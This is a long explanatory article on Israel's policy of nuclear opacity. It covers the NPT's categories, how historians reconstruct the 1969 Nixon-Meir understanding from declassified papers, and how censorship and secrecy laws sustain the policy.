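# Israel's nuclear opacity and the tolerance of an undeclared holdout

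## What is a treaty holdout, and what is nuclear opacity?

Nuclear opacity means having nuclear weapons that others believe exist, but never testing, declaring or officially confirming them. Israel is the usual example. Most governments and independent analysts believe it has had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, and outside estimates put the arsenal at about 90 warheads, the figure in Israel National News' *Study* (2026). Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Since 1969, when President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding, the United States has not pressed Israel to join and has kept quiet about the arsenal in public. The Hebrew word for the policy is *amimut*, and English-language writers often call it "nuclear ambiguity".

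Nearly every state belongs to the NPT. For more than half a century, its members have coexisted with a nuclear-armed state that they all know about but the most powerful of them will not discuss.

### The bargain

Article IX of the NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia later took), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other country counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has nuclear weapons.

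In Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), the five nuclear-weapon states undertake not to hand nuclear weapons to anybody and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. In Article II, all other members undertake not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires those other members, but not the five, to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. The safeguards cover all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities.

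In exchange, Article IV gives every member a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits every member, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline. Most of the world therefore renounced nuclear weapons immediately and under inspection, while the five promised only to negotiate about giving theirs up.

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty called for a conference after twenty-five years to decide whether the treaty should continue. On 11 May 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, as part of a package that included a resolution on the Middle East. By agreeing, the states without nuclear weapons gave up their only built-in leverage, the chance to let the treaty lapse if the five nuclear-weapon states did not disarm.

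The treaty recognises a state as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had "manufactured *and* exploded" a device before 1967. A state that had built a bomb by then but not exploded one would not qualify. Israel could therefore join today only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its weapons and accepting inspections. Changing the rule would take a majority of all members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member with a seat on the IAEA's board.

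The same definition also applies to states outside the treaty. Because Israel counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, the United States would violate Article I if it helped Israel build a bomb, although Israel would not be violating the treaty. Under Article III, members may not supply nuclear material or equipment to any non-nuclear-weapon state, in or out of the treaty, unless safeguards apply to what they send.

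### Staying out, cheating and leaving

Four nuclear-armed states are outside the treaty. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. (South Sudan, independent only since 2011 and without a nuclear programme, has not joined either, and nobody worries about it.)

A holdout is a state that stays outside an agreement and keeps the capability that the agreement restricts. Israel is a holdout from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It may alarm its neighbours and frustrate the treaty's purpose, but it is not violating the treaty because it never joined.

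A violator is a member that breaks the rules it accepted. Iran is the current example, though it disputes the label. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the IAEA's board voted on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its safeguards obligations. Iran had refused to let inspectors into nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Its ambassador answered that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", and Russia and China joined Iran in saying that the decision had no legal basis. Part of the dispute predates the bombing. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* dates an earlier finding of non-compliance to 12 June 2025, the day before Israel's first strikes. The board found that Iran had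 failed to account for material and admit inspectors, but did not find that it had built a weapon.

North Korea invoked the treaty's withdrawal clause, Article X, which allows a member to leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests in jeopardy. The member has to explain those events to the other members and to the Security Council. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended it a day before it would have taken effect, and announced in January 2003 that the withdrawal was complete. It tested its first bomb in 2006. The remaining members have never agreed whether the withdrawal was valid.

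These differences determine which states can be held legally accountable, and for what. The IAEA's board can report Iran to the Security Council because Iran signed an agreement against which the board can judge its conduct. When the board did so in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear work and then imposed several rounds of sanctions. No such agreement covers Israel's weapons programme, so the board has nothing to report. After the vote in September, the American ambassador to the IAEA said that safeguards obligations "are not optional". That is true for members of the NPT, but the treaty's safeguards are optional for Israel because it never accepted them.

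Leaving the treaty is the least clear of these positions. *Israel, India, and Pakistan*, written around the end of 2003 by the nuclear engineer Marvin Miller and the former American arms control official Lawrence Scheinman, describes a loophole that lets a member use its Article IV rights to acquire nuclear technology, frustrate the inspectors and then withdraw under Article X. Iranian officials have kept open the possibility of leaving. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said in September 2026 that the decision would depend on Washington's behaviour and that Iran still held to a religious decree against atomic weapons, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). On 23 November the foreign ministry said that Iran was still a member and had not decided to leave, according to Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出*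 (2026).

The legal categories matter much less politically. Miller and Scheinman accept that there is no legal equivalence between Israel having the bomb and Iran seeking one. They also see some merit in the usual accompanying moral argument, that a democracy which fears annihilation is a safer owner than a government which denies that democracy's right to exist. But they still describe Israel's weapons as a lasting irritant to Iran and Egypt. An Egyptian general has to plan for the warheads whether or not Israel signed the treaty. From his point of view, it is worse that Egypt has to accept inspectors because it signed, while Israel does not.

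### What makes a programme opaque

Under nuclear opacity, a government does not test a nuclear weapon, declare itself a nuclear power or officially confirm that it is one. A test would give other governments physical evidence that their satellites and seismometers can detect. Confirmation is a smaller step than a declaration, since an official only agrees that outside reports are true.

India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion in 1974, and in May 1998 both India and Pakistan tested weapons and declared themselves nuclear powers. Israel, by contrast, has neither publicly tested a nuclear device nor declared itself a nuclear power. *Israel*, a country profile from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, lists no declared tests but notes a widespread belief that Israel tested a device with South Africa in 1979. That claim remains in dispute, and no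 government has admitted to such a test.

Many states without nuclear weapons also refrain from these three things. Israel is different because others believe it has nuclear weapons, and it is content for them to believe so. CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026) describes the policy as hinting at the weapons without ever formally confirming them.

Opacity differs from plain secrecy, and Israel has practised both. Construction of the nuclear centre near the desert town of Dimona began in the late 1950s. When American diplomats flew past the site in a helicopter in early 1960 and asked what it was, their Israeli escort told them it was a textile factory. NewsNation's *As it attacks Iran’s nuclear program, Israel maintains ambiguity about its own* says that Israel kept the work there hidden for a decade. The textile story was meant to stop people from knowing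 what the site was, but Israeli officials now joke about the "textile factory" to allude to the weapons. CNN reported that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu did so in a speech in July 2026. Secrecy fails once outsiders work out what is hidden, and only then does opacity begin, because a weapon can deter others only if they suspect it exists.

Opacity also differs from bluff, although the two can look alike from outside. A bluffing government encourages belief in weapons that it does not have. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American investigators concluded that Saddam Hussein had done something close to this by leaving Iran unsure whether he still had chemical and biological weapons after he had got rid of them. Observers cannot distinguish opacity from bluff by a government's silence and hints alone. They need evidence about reactors, plutonium and missiles, including testimony from people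 who have worked on them. Such evidence is plentiful in Israel's case, so hardly any specialist takes the bluff theory seriously.

Other states could build a nuclear weapon but have not, a condition specialists call latency. Japan has an advanced nuclear industry and tonnes of separated plutonium, all of it under IAEA safeguards, and most experts think it could make a bomb fairly quickly if it chose to. This is lawful because Article II forbids making or acquiring a weapon, not having the technical ability to make one. An opaque state differs from a latent one in that, as far as outsiders can tell, it already has a weapon and declines to say so.

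### Known and acknowledged

Nuclear opacity depends on the difference between a known fact and an acknowledged one. A fact is known when the people who matter believe it on good evidence. It is acknowledged when a government states it officially, so that the government and everyone who deals with it have to act as though it were true. Israel's arsenal is known, but neither Israel nor the United States has ever acknowledged it.

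In June 2026 a Democratic congressman, Joaquin Castro, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio about Israel's nuclear arsenal in an open hearing. Rubio replied that "most of the world assesses that they do" have nuclear weapons. CNN called this perhaps the frankest public assessment by any American diplomat. But Rubio was describing what others think, and he did not give the United States government's own view, although its intelligence agencies presumably have one.

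Slips do not seem to count as acknowledgement either. Israel's usual formula is that it will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the region. In December 2006 Prime Minister Ehud Olmert went beyond that formula and "in effect" confirmed the arsenal, according to a post in *Israel’s bomb*, a collection from the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk. Twenty years later the policy of opacity is still in place. Other governments could have treated his words as an admission, but Washington chose not to. Acknowledgement evidently also depends on whether governments are willing to treat a leader's words as official.

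They have reason to be careful, because official statements can have legal consequences that private knowledge does not. Pakistan is the clearest example. Under the Pressler amendment, an American law of 1985, Pakistan could receive aid only if the president certified that it did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents certified this while Pakistan was helping to fight the Soviet army in Afghanistan. In 1990, after the Soviets had left, President George H. W. Bush did not, and sanctions followed. Pakistan's programme had advanced in the meantime, so the timing does not prove that politics alone decided the matter. But Pakistan had been working towards a bomb for well over a decade by then, and the aid was cut off only when the president withheld certification. Open acknowledgement of Israel's weapons might likewise expose the country to sanctions or an arms embargo, as CNN points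 out.

### Tacit tolerance

Tacit tolerance means that those who could punish or expose a holdout decide, without saying so, to do neither. They must know what the holdout is doing and have some power to act on it. The term therefore fits the United States, which gives Israel aid and sells it arms, much better than it fits Jordan.

Tacit acceptance separates Israel from India and Pakistan, the other two states that never joined the treaty. Miller and Scheinman observe that by 2003 Washington had come to treat all three arsenals as accomplished facts to be managed rather than opposed, but could admit this only about India and Pakistan. Secretary of State Colin Powell said openly that he did not expect either of those two countries to give up its weapons, but he did not mention Israel.

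Critics and defenders of American policy disagree about whether tolerance amounts to approval. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) thinks it does, or comes close. Beyond Nuclear International's *A new report from ICAN looks at the reality and implications* (2024) calls American policy a "tacit endorsement" of proliferation. A defender of the policy would say the United States opposed the Israeli programme at first, failed to stop it, and then chose the least damaging way to live with the result.

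That quarrel rests on two claims about how tolerance affects a treaty. One is that tolerance steadies the regime by keeping a breach of the general rule out of sight. On this view, as long as Israel does not announce its weapons and Washington does not confirm them, Arab governments are under less pressure to respond with weapons of their own, and no government has to defend the exception in public. The claim depends on whether neighbours respond to official admission of the bomb or to its existence, because silence achieves little if its existence is enough to make them respond.

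The rival claim is that tolerance weakens the regime by showing that the rules depend on who one's friends are. Miller and Scheinman say that when the United States could not prevent a country from getting the bomb, its attitude has depended on whether the government was friendly or hostile. They argue that accepting the outsiders' weapons erodes support for the treaty among the members that gave theirs up. This hypocrisy would weaken the regime only if those members acted on their objection to it, for example by refusing stricter inspections, blocking agreement when they meet, or eventually leaving the treaty.

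## What did Nixon and Meir agree in 1969, and how is it known?

Nixon and Meir reached their understanding in a private conversation in the Oval Office on 26 September 1969. As far as historians can tell, Meir promised that Israel would not test a nuclear weapon, announce one or let its programme become visible in any other way, and Nixon stopped pressing Israel about it. Neither government has published these terms. The Washington Times (2009) reported that no single document describes the accord, and nobody has found a record of what the two leaders said.

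Historians have worked out the 1969 understanding from papers that American officials wrote before and after the meeting. Many of these papers are public thanks to Avner Cohen, a historian of the Israeli programme, and William Burr of the National Security Archive, a private research group at George Washington University that gets government records declassified. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) contains about thirty of them, and Cohen and Burr's article *Israel crosses the threshold* (2006) draws on them. More followed in Burr and Cohen's *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969* (2014), eight years after the Archive first asked for them. Most of the newer papers come from a Pentagon file that opens with Richardson's *Israel's Nuclear Program* (1969), a memorandum to Nixon from Elliot Richardson, the second-ranking official at the State Department. Cohen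 and Burr have therefore shaped most of what outsiders know about the episode, although anyone can check the documents.

### Dimona and the American visits

Israel secretly began building the reactor near Dimona in 1958. The Institute for Palestine Studies traces the project to secret agreements with France and Norway. The early 1960 story that the site was a textile factory lasted less than a year.

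In December 1960 the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, an American government panel, reported that Dimona would include a plant for producing plutonium and that the plant was tied to weapons, according to Ynetnews' *Declassified documents reveal when US learned Israel was inching toward nuclear bomb*. A reactor leaves its plutonium mixed into the used fuel, and such a plant separates it so that it can be used in a bomb. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* adds that all now-known American intelligence reports from then until the late 1960s left the question of the plant open, although the 1960 finding was correct.

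President John F. Kennedy feared that twenty or thirty countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade or two. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Documents Reveal Israel's Nuclear Deceit of the US* describes how he confronted two Israeli prime ministers, David Ben-Gurion and Levi Eshkol, over Dimona. This led to roughly annual visits to the site by American experts, which continued under President Lyndon Johnson.

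The visits did not work because Israel was good at hiding what it was doing. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) uses newly declassified documents to describe how Israel continued its weapons work despite the inspections. In their earlier article, Cohen and Burr concluded that Israel reached the nuclear threshold by late 1966 and decided not to test. Yet in January 1968 the State Department's official view was still that Israel had not started a weapons programme. Some intelligence officials suspected that politics had influenced this judgement. Early in 1969 Pentagon officials acknowledged that the visits had given them no hard evidence of weapons work, although by then they were fairly sure it was going on.

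The terms of the American visits to Dimona were part of the problem. Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador in Washington, told American negotiators in November 1968 that his government had carefully avoided the word "inspect" for these visits and that a visitor was a guest, according to the minutes in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The last team went in July 1969. According to the National Security Archive, the Israelis restricted it so much that it could not make a full examination, and the American ambassador asked Meir for another visit without success. Some of the visiting experts also blamed Washington, which they thought was unwilling to back a real inspection in which they could ask direct questions.

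### Two meanings of "introduce"

Since 1965 Israel had promised the United States that it would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968 the Americans found out that Israel did not consider this non-introduction pledge a promise not to build nuclear weapons, although it sounded like one.

The occasion was the sale to Israel of fifty F-4 Phantoms, among the most advanced fighter-bombers in the world. The NPT had opened for signature that summer, and American officials thought the sale was their last good chance to get Israel to sign. Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, led the talks for the United States. In an October memorandum, he wrote that in return for the planes he wanted Israel to acquire no strategic missiles or nuclear weapons without American knowledge or consent, to admit inspectors to specified sites twice a year, and to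 sign and ratify the NPT.

Warnke told Rabin that the sale would make the United States Israel's principal arms supplier, so Israel's weapons would now directly affect American security. On 5 November he added that the United States had learned facts about the Israeli programme that came as a "surprise and shock". Rabin asked what they were, but the censors have never released Warnke's reply.

Three days later Rabin rejected the conditions. He said Israel had not come to "mortgage the sovereignty of the State of Israel", even for fifty Phantoms. He offered to promise that the planes would not carry nuclear weapons, and to repeat the pledge.

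Rabin gave what he called his personal view of the pledge's meaning, that a country introduces a nuclear weapon when it tests the weapon and makes its existence public. American officials recorded him in 1969 as requiring both steps, while Burr and Cohen summarise him as saying that either would do. An untested and unannounced bomb would not count as introduced under either version. Rabin argued that nuclear weapons exist to deter, and that deterrence needs public acknowledgement. By that logic a hidden bomb does not yet deter, so it has not been introduced. Warnke answered that physical possession was enough. Many years later he told Cohen that when he heard Rabin's definition he realised that Israel already had the bomb.

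The two governments never settled the point, because Johnson told Warnke to stop pressing it. They closed the sale with an exchange of letters in which each kept its own interpretation. Israel repeated its pledge, and Warnke replied that the United States would treat "physical possession and control" of nuclear arms as introducing them. His letter appears in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*.

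Israel had good reason to reject the American definition, which would have turned its pledge into a promise not to have the bomb, a promise it may already have broken. The United States had good reason to reject the Israeli one, because accepting it would have meant approving an untested arsenal in writing a few months after signing the NPT, and losing its grounds for cancelling the sale. The contract let Washington withdraw in "unusual and compelling circumstances", and Warnke had written in his letter that a breach of the pledge would count. Nixon therefore inherited a contract that, under the American definition, he could cancel if Israel had built a bomb. This gave the United States, as the supplier, a reason to ask whether it had.

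### The policy review of 1969

Nixon took office in January 1969. On 5 February he told his officials that he would ratify the NPT, but forbade them to plan any pressure on other countries to join.

Warnke, who stayed on for a few weeks, urged the new administration to act before Israel finished a weapon. On 15 February he wrote to Melvin Laird, the new secretary of defense, that Israel's programme was the single most dangerous phenomenon in an already dangerous region. Once Israel had a bomb, he argued, the United States could do little except stop delivering the Phantoms. That would not persuade Israel to give up the bomb, and it would increase Israel's need for conventional arms. Laird, a Republican with no reason to protect Johnson's policies, agreed and asked for a meeting at the White House.

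Joseph Sisco, who ran Middle East policy at the State Department, was just as worried and much less hopeful. In April he wrote that Israeli technicians apparently had permission to develop the ability to build a bomb at short notice. They might stop at the "last wire", with every component ready and only assembly and testing left. He thought only an open confrontation could stop them, but that it would cause extraordinary political controversy in America. He also thought half-measures with arms deliveries would probably backfire.

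On 11 April Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a review called National Security Study Memorandum 40, or NSSM 40. He limited it to a handful of officials and left out the government's arms control agency and the Atomic Energy Commission, which conducted the Dimona visits. From the beginning, the White House was asking who would know about the bomb as well as whether Israel had it. Kissinger asked the officials to consider several situations, including one in which the United States knew that Israel had completed a nuclear device but the Arabs did not, and another in which the Arabs also knew.

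The departments answered on 30 May. They agreed that Israel should sign the NPT and promise not to produce nuclear weapons, and that a major American effort was justified, but they disagreed about the Phantoms.

The State Department saw a contradiction in threatening to withhold conventional arms. If Israel were short of them, it would have more reason to finish its nuclear weapons, and the Israelis would know this and doubt the threat. Americans would also find it hard to accept an arms cut-off while Arab commandos were attacking Israel. The department wanted to save its influence for the peace settlement it was trying to arrange between Israel and the Arabs. It preferred to start with persuasion and keep sanctions in reserve.

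The Pentagon replied that there was little real contradiction. Israel's forces would be superior to those of its neighbours for at least another year, so the United States could hold back aircraft for a while without endangering Israel. Israel also had no other dependable supplier. Pentagon officials put the chance of getting the assurances without a public confrontation at about 75 per cent. They did not explain the figure, and it looks like a guess. But they were surely right that years of polite requests had achieved nothing, and the State Department conceded this in the same study.

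Even the officials who wanted to be tough were ready to settle for less than they planned to demand. At a meeting on 26 June, David Packard, Laird's deputy, said that the United States could live with a secret Israeli research programme if Israel signed the NPT and gave suitable assurances about deployment. Under the plan that came out of the review, American negotiators would demand that Israel not possess a nuclear explosive device, but would privately tolerate anything short of an assembled one. The argument inside the government was therefore about how much to tolerate. Nixon went further than these officials had proposed and tolerated what was probably a finished bomb in a country that had not joined the treaty.

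Under the plan, Packard and Richardson would question Rabin without making an explicit threat at first, relying on the approaching September delivery of the first Phantoms to put pressure on Israel. Packard sent the plan to Laird on 14 July with a memorandum warning that if the president did not press the Israelis, he would "involve us in a conspiracy with Israel" over matters dangerous to American security. Packard reported that Kissinger, Richardson, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the director of the CIA all broadly supported the plan.

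Two days later Kissinger told Richardson by telephone that Nixon was "leery" of using the Phantoms to exert pressure, which removed the leverage the plan depended on.

Kissinger set out his thinking in a long draft, *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'* (1969), which archivists date to 19 July. He still saw some use for the Phantoms as a bargaining tool. But he warned that withholding them would bring "enormous political pressure" at home and force the White House to disclose what it hoped to hide, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts* reported. He considered public knowledge of an Israeli bomb almost as dangerous as the bomb itself. If the programme became known, the Arabs would try to match it and would turn to Moscow for help. The Soviets might not want to pay for that, so they might "have an incentive not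 to know", as Fox News' *Newly Released Documents Show Nixon White House Concerns About Israeli Nukes* quotes him. Ideally the United States would stop Israel from having the bomb. At a minimum, Kissinger wrote, it wanted to keep Israeli possession from becoming "an established international fact".

The draft comes closer to stating the policy Nixon adopted than any other known American paper from that summer. But Burr and Cohen found nothing in the file to show how Kissinger used the draft or whether Nixon ever received it, so it may not have been the basis for the policy.

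### Three questions and three answers

Richardson and Packard met Rabin on 29 July 1969. Richardson told him that an Israeli bomb would be a tragedy for the Middle East and a direct threat to American security, and asked him about possession of nuclear weapons, the Jericho missile and the NPT. Rabin answered none of these questions. He pointed out that the Americans already had the Dimona visits, which no other friendly country allowed them. Richardson and Packard refused his request to have the first Phantoms a month early, but that was all the pressure they could apply.

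Rabin then waited, and in late August he told Richardson that the subject was difficult for his government a month before an election and suggested leaving it for Meir's visit. The first Phantoms arrived in Israel in early September, on schedule. Later that month the State Department advised Nixon that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb", and urged him to press Meir on all three points anyway.

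Nixon and Meir met alone on 26 September, while Kissinger met separately with Rabin and the secretary of state. Israel gave its answers afterwards, first informally to Kissinger, who reported them to Nixon on 7 October, and then formally to Richardson on 15 October.

| Question of 29 July | Answer that Kissinger reported on 7 October | Formal answer of 15 October |
|---|---|---|
| Will Israel promise not to possess nuclear weapons? | Israel will not become a nuclear power. | "Introduction" means changing from a non-nuclear-weapon country into a nuclear-weapon country. |
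| Will Israel promise not to produce or deploy the Jericho missile? | Israel will not deploy strategic missiles until at least 1972. | Israel will have no operational missiles for at least three years. |
| Will Israel sign the NPT? | The new government will consider it. | Israel can say nothing more until a new government takes office after the election. |

Rabin had avoided the word "possess". Kissinger asked him how a country could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons, and Rabin replied only that his government preferred its own wording. Kissinger nevertheless advised Nixon to accept the wording because he thought it sounded close to the promise in Article II of the NPT not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. US officials could then regard Israel as having privately accepted the treaty's main obligation.

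Rabin told Richardson that Israel's formal answer followed the language of the NPT. It did use the treaty's categories, but not its prohibitions. Israel had missed the treaty's 1967 cut-off, so under the treaty it could never become a nuclear-weapon state, however many bombs it built. If that was what the formula meant, Israel had promised not to do something that was impossible by definition. Richardson told Nixon that the answer was "not directly responsive", and that the reply on missiles in effect confirmed that Israel meant to deploy them eventually.

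Kissinger seems to have understood that the formula was useful simply because it existed. In November he told Nixon that it would give the administration a rationale "for standing down", since the record would show an Israeli assurance.

Israel's answer on the NPT came last. In January 1970 Sisco and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs still wanted to push Israel to sign. On 23 February Rabin went alone to see Kissinger and told him that, in light of the September conversation between Nixon and Meir, Israel did not intend to sign the treaty. He also asked for an assurance that Washington would not link the treaty to arms sales. Kissinger was noncommittal and said he would pass the message on. According to Cohen and Burr, a decade of American efforts to curb the programme ended with this meeting.

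The White House then ended the Dimona visits without telling the officials who dealt with them. In June 1970 a member of the State Department's Israel desk was still trying to schedule the next one. Laird later recalled that Kissinger kept the proposal away from the senior review group because he feared the others would outvote him. By 1975 the State Department was itself refusing to tell Congress that it was certain Israel had the bomb.

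### What the papers establish

The months before and after the meeting are well documented. Records from the time include the three questions, Rabin's answers, Nixon's approval of Kissinger's advice to accept the assurances on weapons and missiles, and Rabin's message of February 1970.

The best evidence of what was said at the meeting is what Kissinger wrote to Nixon that autumn. He noted that Nixon had told Meir his main concern was that Israel "make no visible introduction of nuclear weapons" and carry out no nuclear tests. Kissinger had not been in the room, but he was writing to the man who had, and he had little reason to misreport Nixon's words. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that Nixon asked Israel to keep any nuclear weapons out of sight. This also means that he had adopted something very close to Rabin's definition of "introduce", which Warnke had rejected ten months earlier.

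In what they call informed speculation, Cohen and Burr suggest that Meir probably acknowledged to Nixon, openly or by implication, that Israel had a weapons capability. They point out that she had wanted to tell the Americans the truth since the early 1960s, and that Nixon said on television in 1992 that he knew for certain that Israel had the bomb. Nixon's remark is weak evidence, because he had other sources. In early September 1969 the director of the CIA sent him an envelope that only he was to open. Its contents have disappeared from the file, but Cohen and Burr think they concerned the Israeli programme.

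Historians also infer that the two leaders struck a bargain, rather than each drawing their own conclusions from a sympathetic talk. Rabin wrote in his memoirs that they reached informal understandings which nobody recorded. Both governments' later behaviour fits a bargain well, since the Americans stopped pressing Israel and visiting Dimona, and Israel did not declare or openly test a weapon.

The evidence about the NPT is less consistent. In October Nixon approved Kissinger's recommendation to tell Rabin that the president wanted Meir to make "a vigorous personal effort" to win her cabinet's approval for the treaty. That is an odd request if Nixon had told her in September that she need not sign. Yet the following February Rabin cited that September conversation as the reason Israel would not sign. Perhaps Nixon had said something to Meir that he kept from Kissinger, who wrote in October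 that she might have made a private commitment he did not know about. Perhaps the request was made only for the record. Or Meir may have taken more from the conversation than Nixon meant to give. If so, part of the understanding took shape over the following months, as Israel tested how much Washington would accept and Washington did not object.

Nixon told the American ambassador to Israel that he had dictated a record of his meeting with Meir. In December 1969 a member of Kissinger's staff asked for it, arguing that the few people who had to carry out the president's wishes ought to know them. Kissinger wrote on the request that he had never seen the record. Meir refused for the rest of her life to say what Nixon had told her. Without the record, nobody can say whether the two leaders discussed the Dimona visits, or how long they expected the arrangement to last. The intelligence that alarmed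 the Pentagon in early 1969 also remains secret.

More recently released documents have not filled these gaps. Those behind Cohen and Burr's 2025 article concern how Israel misled American inspectors, and the intelligence report on Dimona dates from 1960. They help clarify how much Washington could have known early on, but not what Nixon told Meir.

### Why Nixon chose not to press

Nixon left so little in writing that his reasons are much harder to establish than his decision.

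Nixon had leverage over Israel and decided not to use it. He ruled out using the Phantoms to put pressure on Israel in July, when his officials still hoped to stop it from assembling a weapon and the Pentagon thought that a threat would probably succeed. A threat might have failed, and no one can now test the State Department's serious worry that it would make Israel speed up its programme. By the time Meir arrived, Nixon may have had no real choice, because Israel may well have had a bomb and nobody had a good idea for making it give one up. Timothy Naftali, then the director of the Nixon Library, told the Los Angeles Times that the documents give a sense of "the limits on American power".

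Withholding aircraft from Israel as leverage was politically risky at home, and Sisco and Kissinger both predicted an uproar if the administration did it. Nixon probably considered this, but no released paper shows him giving it as a reason.

The Nixon Foundation argues that if the Israeli programme had become public, the Soviet Union would almost certainly have promised the Arabs a nuclear capability of their own, and the danger of a wider war would have grown. This matches Kissinger's draft memorandum and what Nixon apparently asked of Meir. The State Department and the Pentagon, however, thought it extremely unlikely that Moscow would give the Arabs nuclear weapons, and expected it to offer vague public support and more conventional arms. Nixon was already reluctant on 16 July, three days before the date on Kissinger's draft, so the draft cannot have changed his mind, although Kissinger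 may have made the same case to him earlier in conversation. The strategic argument explains why Nixon wanted the programme kept invisible better than it explains why he would not try to stop it.

Sympathy for Israel probably mattered too. Rabin expected a Republican administration to be more understanding of Israel's security needs than Johnson's had been. Cohen and Burr's *Don't Like That Israel Has the Bomb?* (2014) suggests that Nixon found nuclear weapons tolerable in the hands of close allies, and that he may have given personal assurances to some Israelis before he took office. It cites no document for those assurances.

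Nixon's doubts about the NPT have the firmest documentary support. The 5 February order against pressing countries to join came before Warnke's warning to Laird and was not specifically about Israel. Morton Halperin, who worked for Kissinger at the time, remembered lobbying Kissinger on the treaty and being told that any country with serious security problems would try to get the bomb and that the United States should not interfere. Nixon did let Richardson ask Rabin for Israel's signature, and in October he approved asking Meir for it. He was evidently happy to have Israel in the treaty if he did not have to give up anything for it.

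That largely explains the outcome. Laird, Packard and Warnke assumed that Israel's signature on the Non-Proliferation Treaty was worth a quarrel with Israel, and perhaps with Congress. Nixon did not value the treaty that highly, and once he had ruled out using the Phantoms as leverage, secrecy was the only thing he still wanted that Meir was willing to give. The officials who had spent the spring arguing for pressure never learned exactly what he had decided.

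## How does Israel keep an arsenal that it neither tests nor declares?

Nixon had asked Meir not to test nuclear weapons or make them visible. That is hard in a small country with a competitive press, where thousands of people have worked at Dimona. Israeli governments have managed it for more than half a century with one stock sentence, a military censor, severe secrecy laws and politicians' habit of avoiding the subject.

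### The sentence, the censor and the law

Israel's official position remains the non-introduction pledge, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction*. Officials repeat it almost word for word, whatever the question. A minister who improvised would eventually reveal something, because even denying one point would make silence on the next informative. The wording also lets officials avoid lying, at least under Rabin's definition of "introduce".

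Israeli journalists must submit articles on nuclear matters before publication to a military censor, whose powers date back to emergency regulations that the British issued in 1945. The censor generally lets them repeat what has already appeared abroad if they attribute it, so they add "according to foreign sources" to things their readers have known for decades. Israelis can therefore learn a good deal about the arsenal without any Israeli confirming it. When the Israeli news site Ynet reported a new American estimate of the arsenal in November 2026, it put the figures in its headline in quotation marks and told readers that the details came from the American article and that the censor had approved them.

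Politicians use the convention too. In August 2022 Prime Minister Yair Lapid told a gathering at the Israel Atomic Energy Commission, which runs Dimona, that "other capabilities", as the foreign media call them, keep Israel alive.

Some Israelis see the censor's approval as a message. The Russian-language site Israelinfo (2026) noted that many outlets had published the November estimate at the same time, all with the censor's permission, and concluded that somebody wanted the story out and that Israel was boasting. That may be right, but the censor has allowed foreign estimates for years, and editors needed no prompting to publish this one.

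Israeli sources get much rougher treatment. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) describes how the censors banned a book about the Israeli bomb by two local journalists, Eli Teicher and Ami Dor-On. Dan Raviv, the CBS correspondent in Tel Aviv, flew to Rome in February 1980 to broadcast a story that drew on the manuscript. Defence minister Ezer Weizman personally ordered that Raviv's press credentials be withdrawn.

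Israel backs up its censorship with criminal law, under which passing secret information to an unauthorised person is punishable even if no enemy is involved. In 2001 the police arrested Yitzhak Yaakov, a retired brigadier general in his seventies who had once run the army's weapons development, because he had talked to a journalist and written memoirs. A court acquitted him of intending to harm the state but convicted him of passing on secrets without authority, and gave him a suspended sentence.

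The government publishes no nuclear doctrine and has not officially told Israelis when their country might use nuclear weapons or who could give the order. According to the BESA Center (2026), an Israeli think tank, a new law requires each incoming government to write a national security strategy within 150 days, but the nuclear part will probably stay classified. A parliamentary committee hears about the programme behind closed doors. The Knesset held its first open debate on nuclear weapons only in February 2000, after Issam Makhoul, an Arab member from a communist-led party, petitioned the Supreme Court for one. The debate lasted less than an hour, and several members walked out.

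### Why not testing matters

A country can build a basic atomic bomb without testing it. The United States dropped an untested uranium design on Hiroshima, and South Africa later built six untested uranium bombs. Israel's weapons are thought to use plutonium, which makes the design harder because conventional explosives have to squeeze the metal evenly within millionths of a second. But engineers can check much of that process by firing the explosives around another heavy metal.

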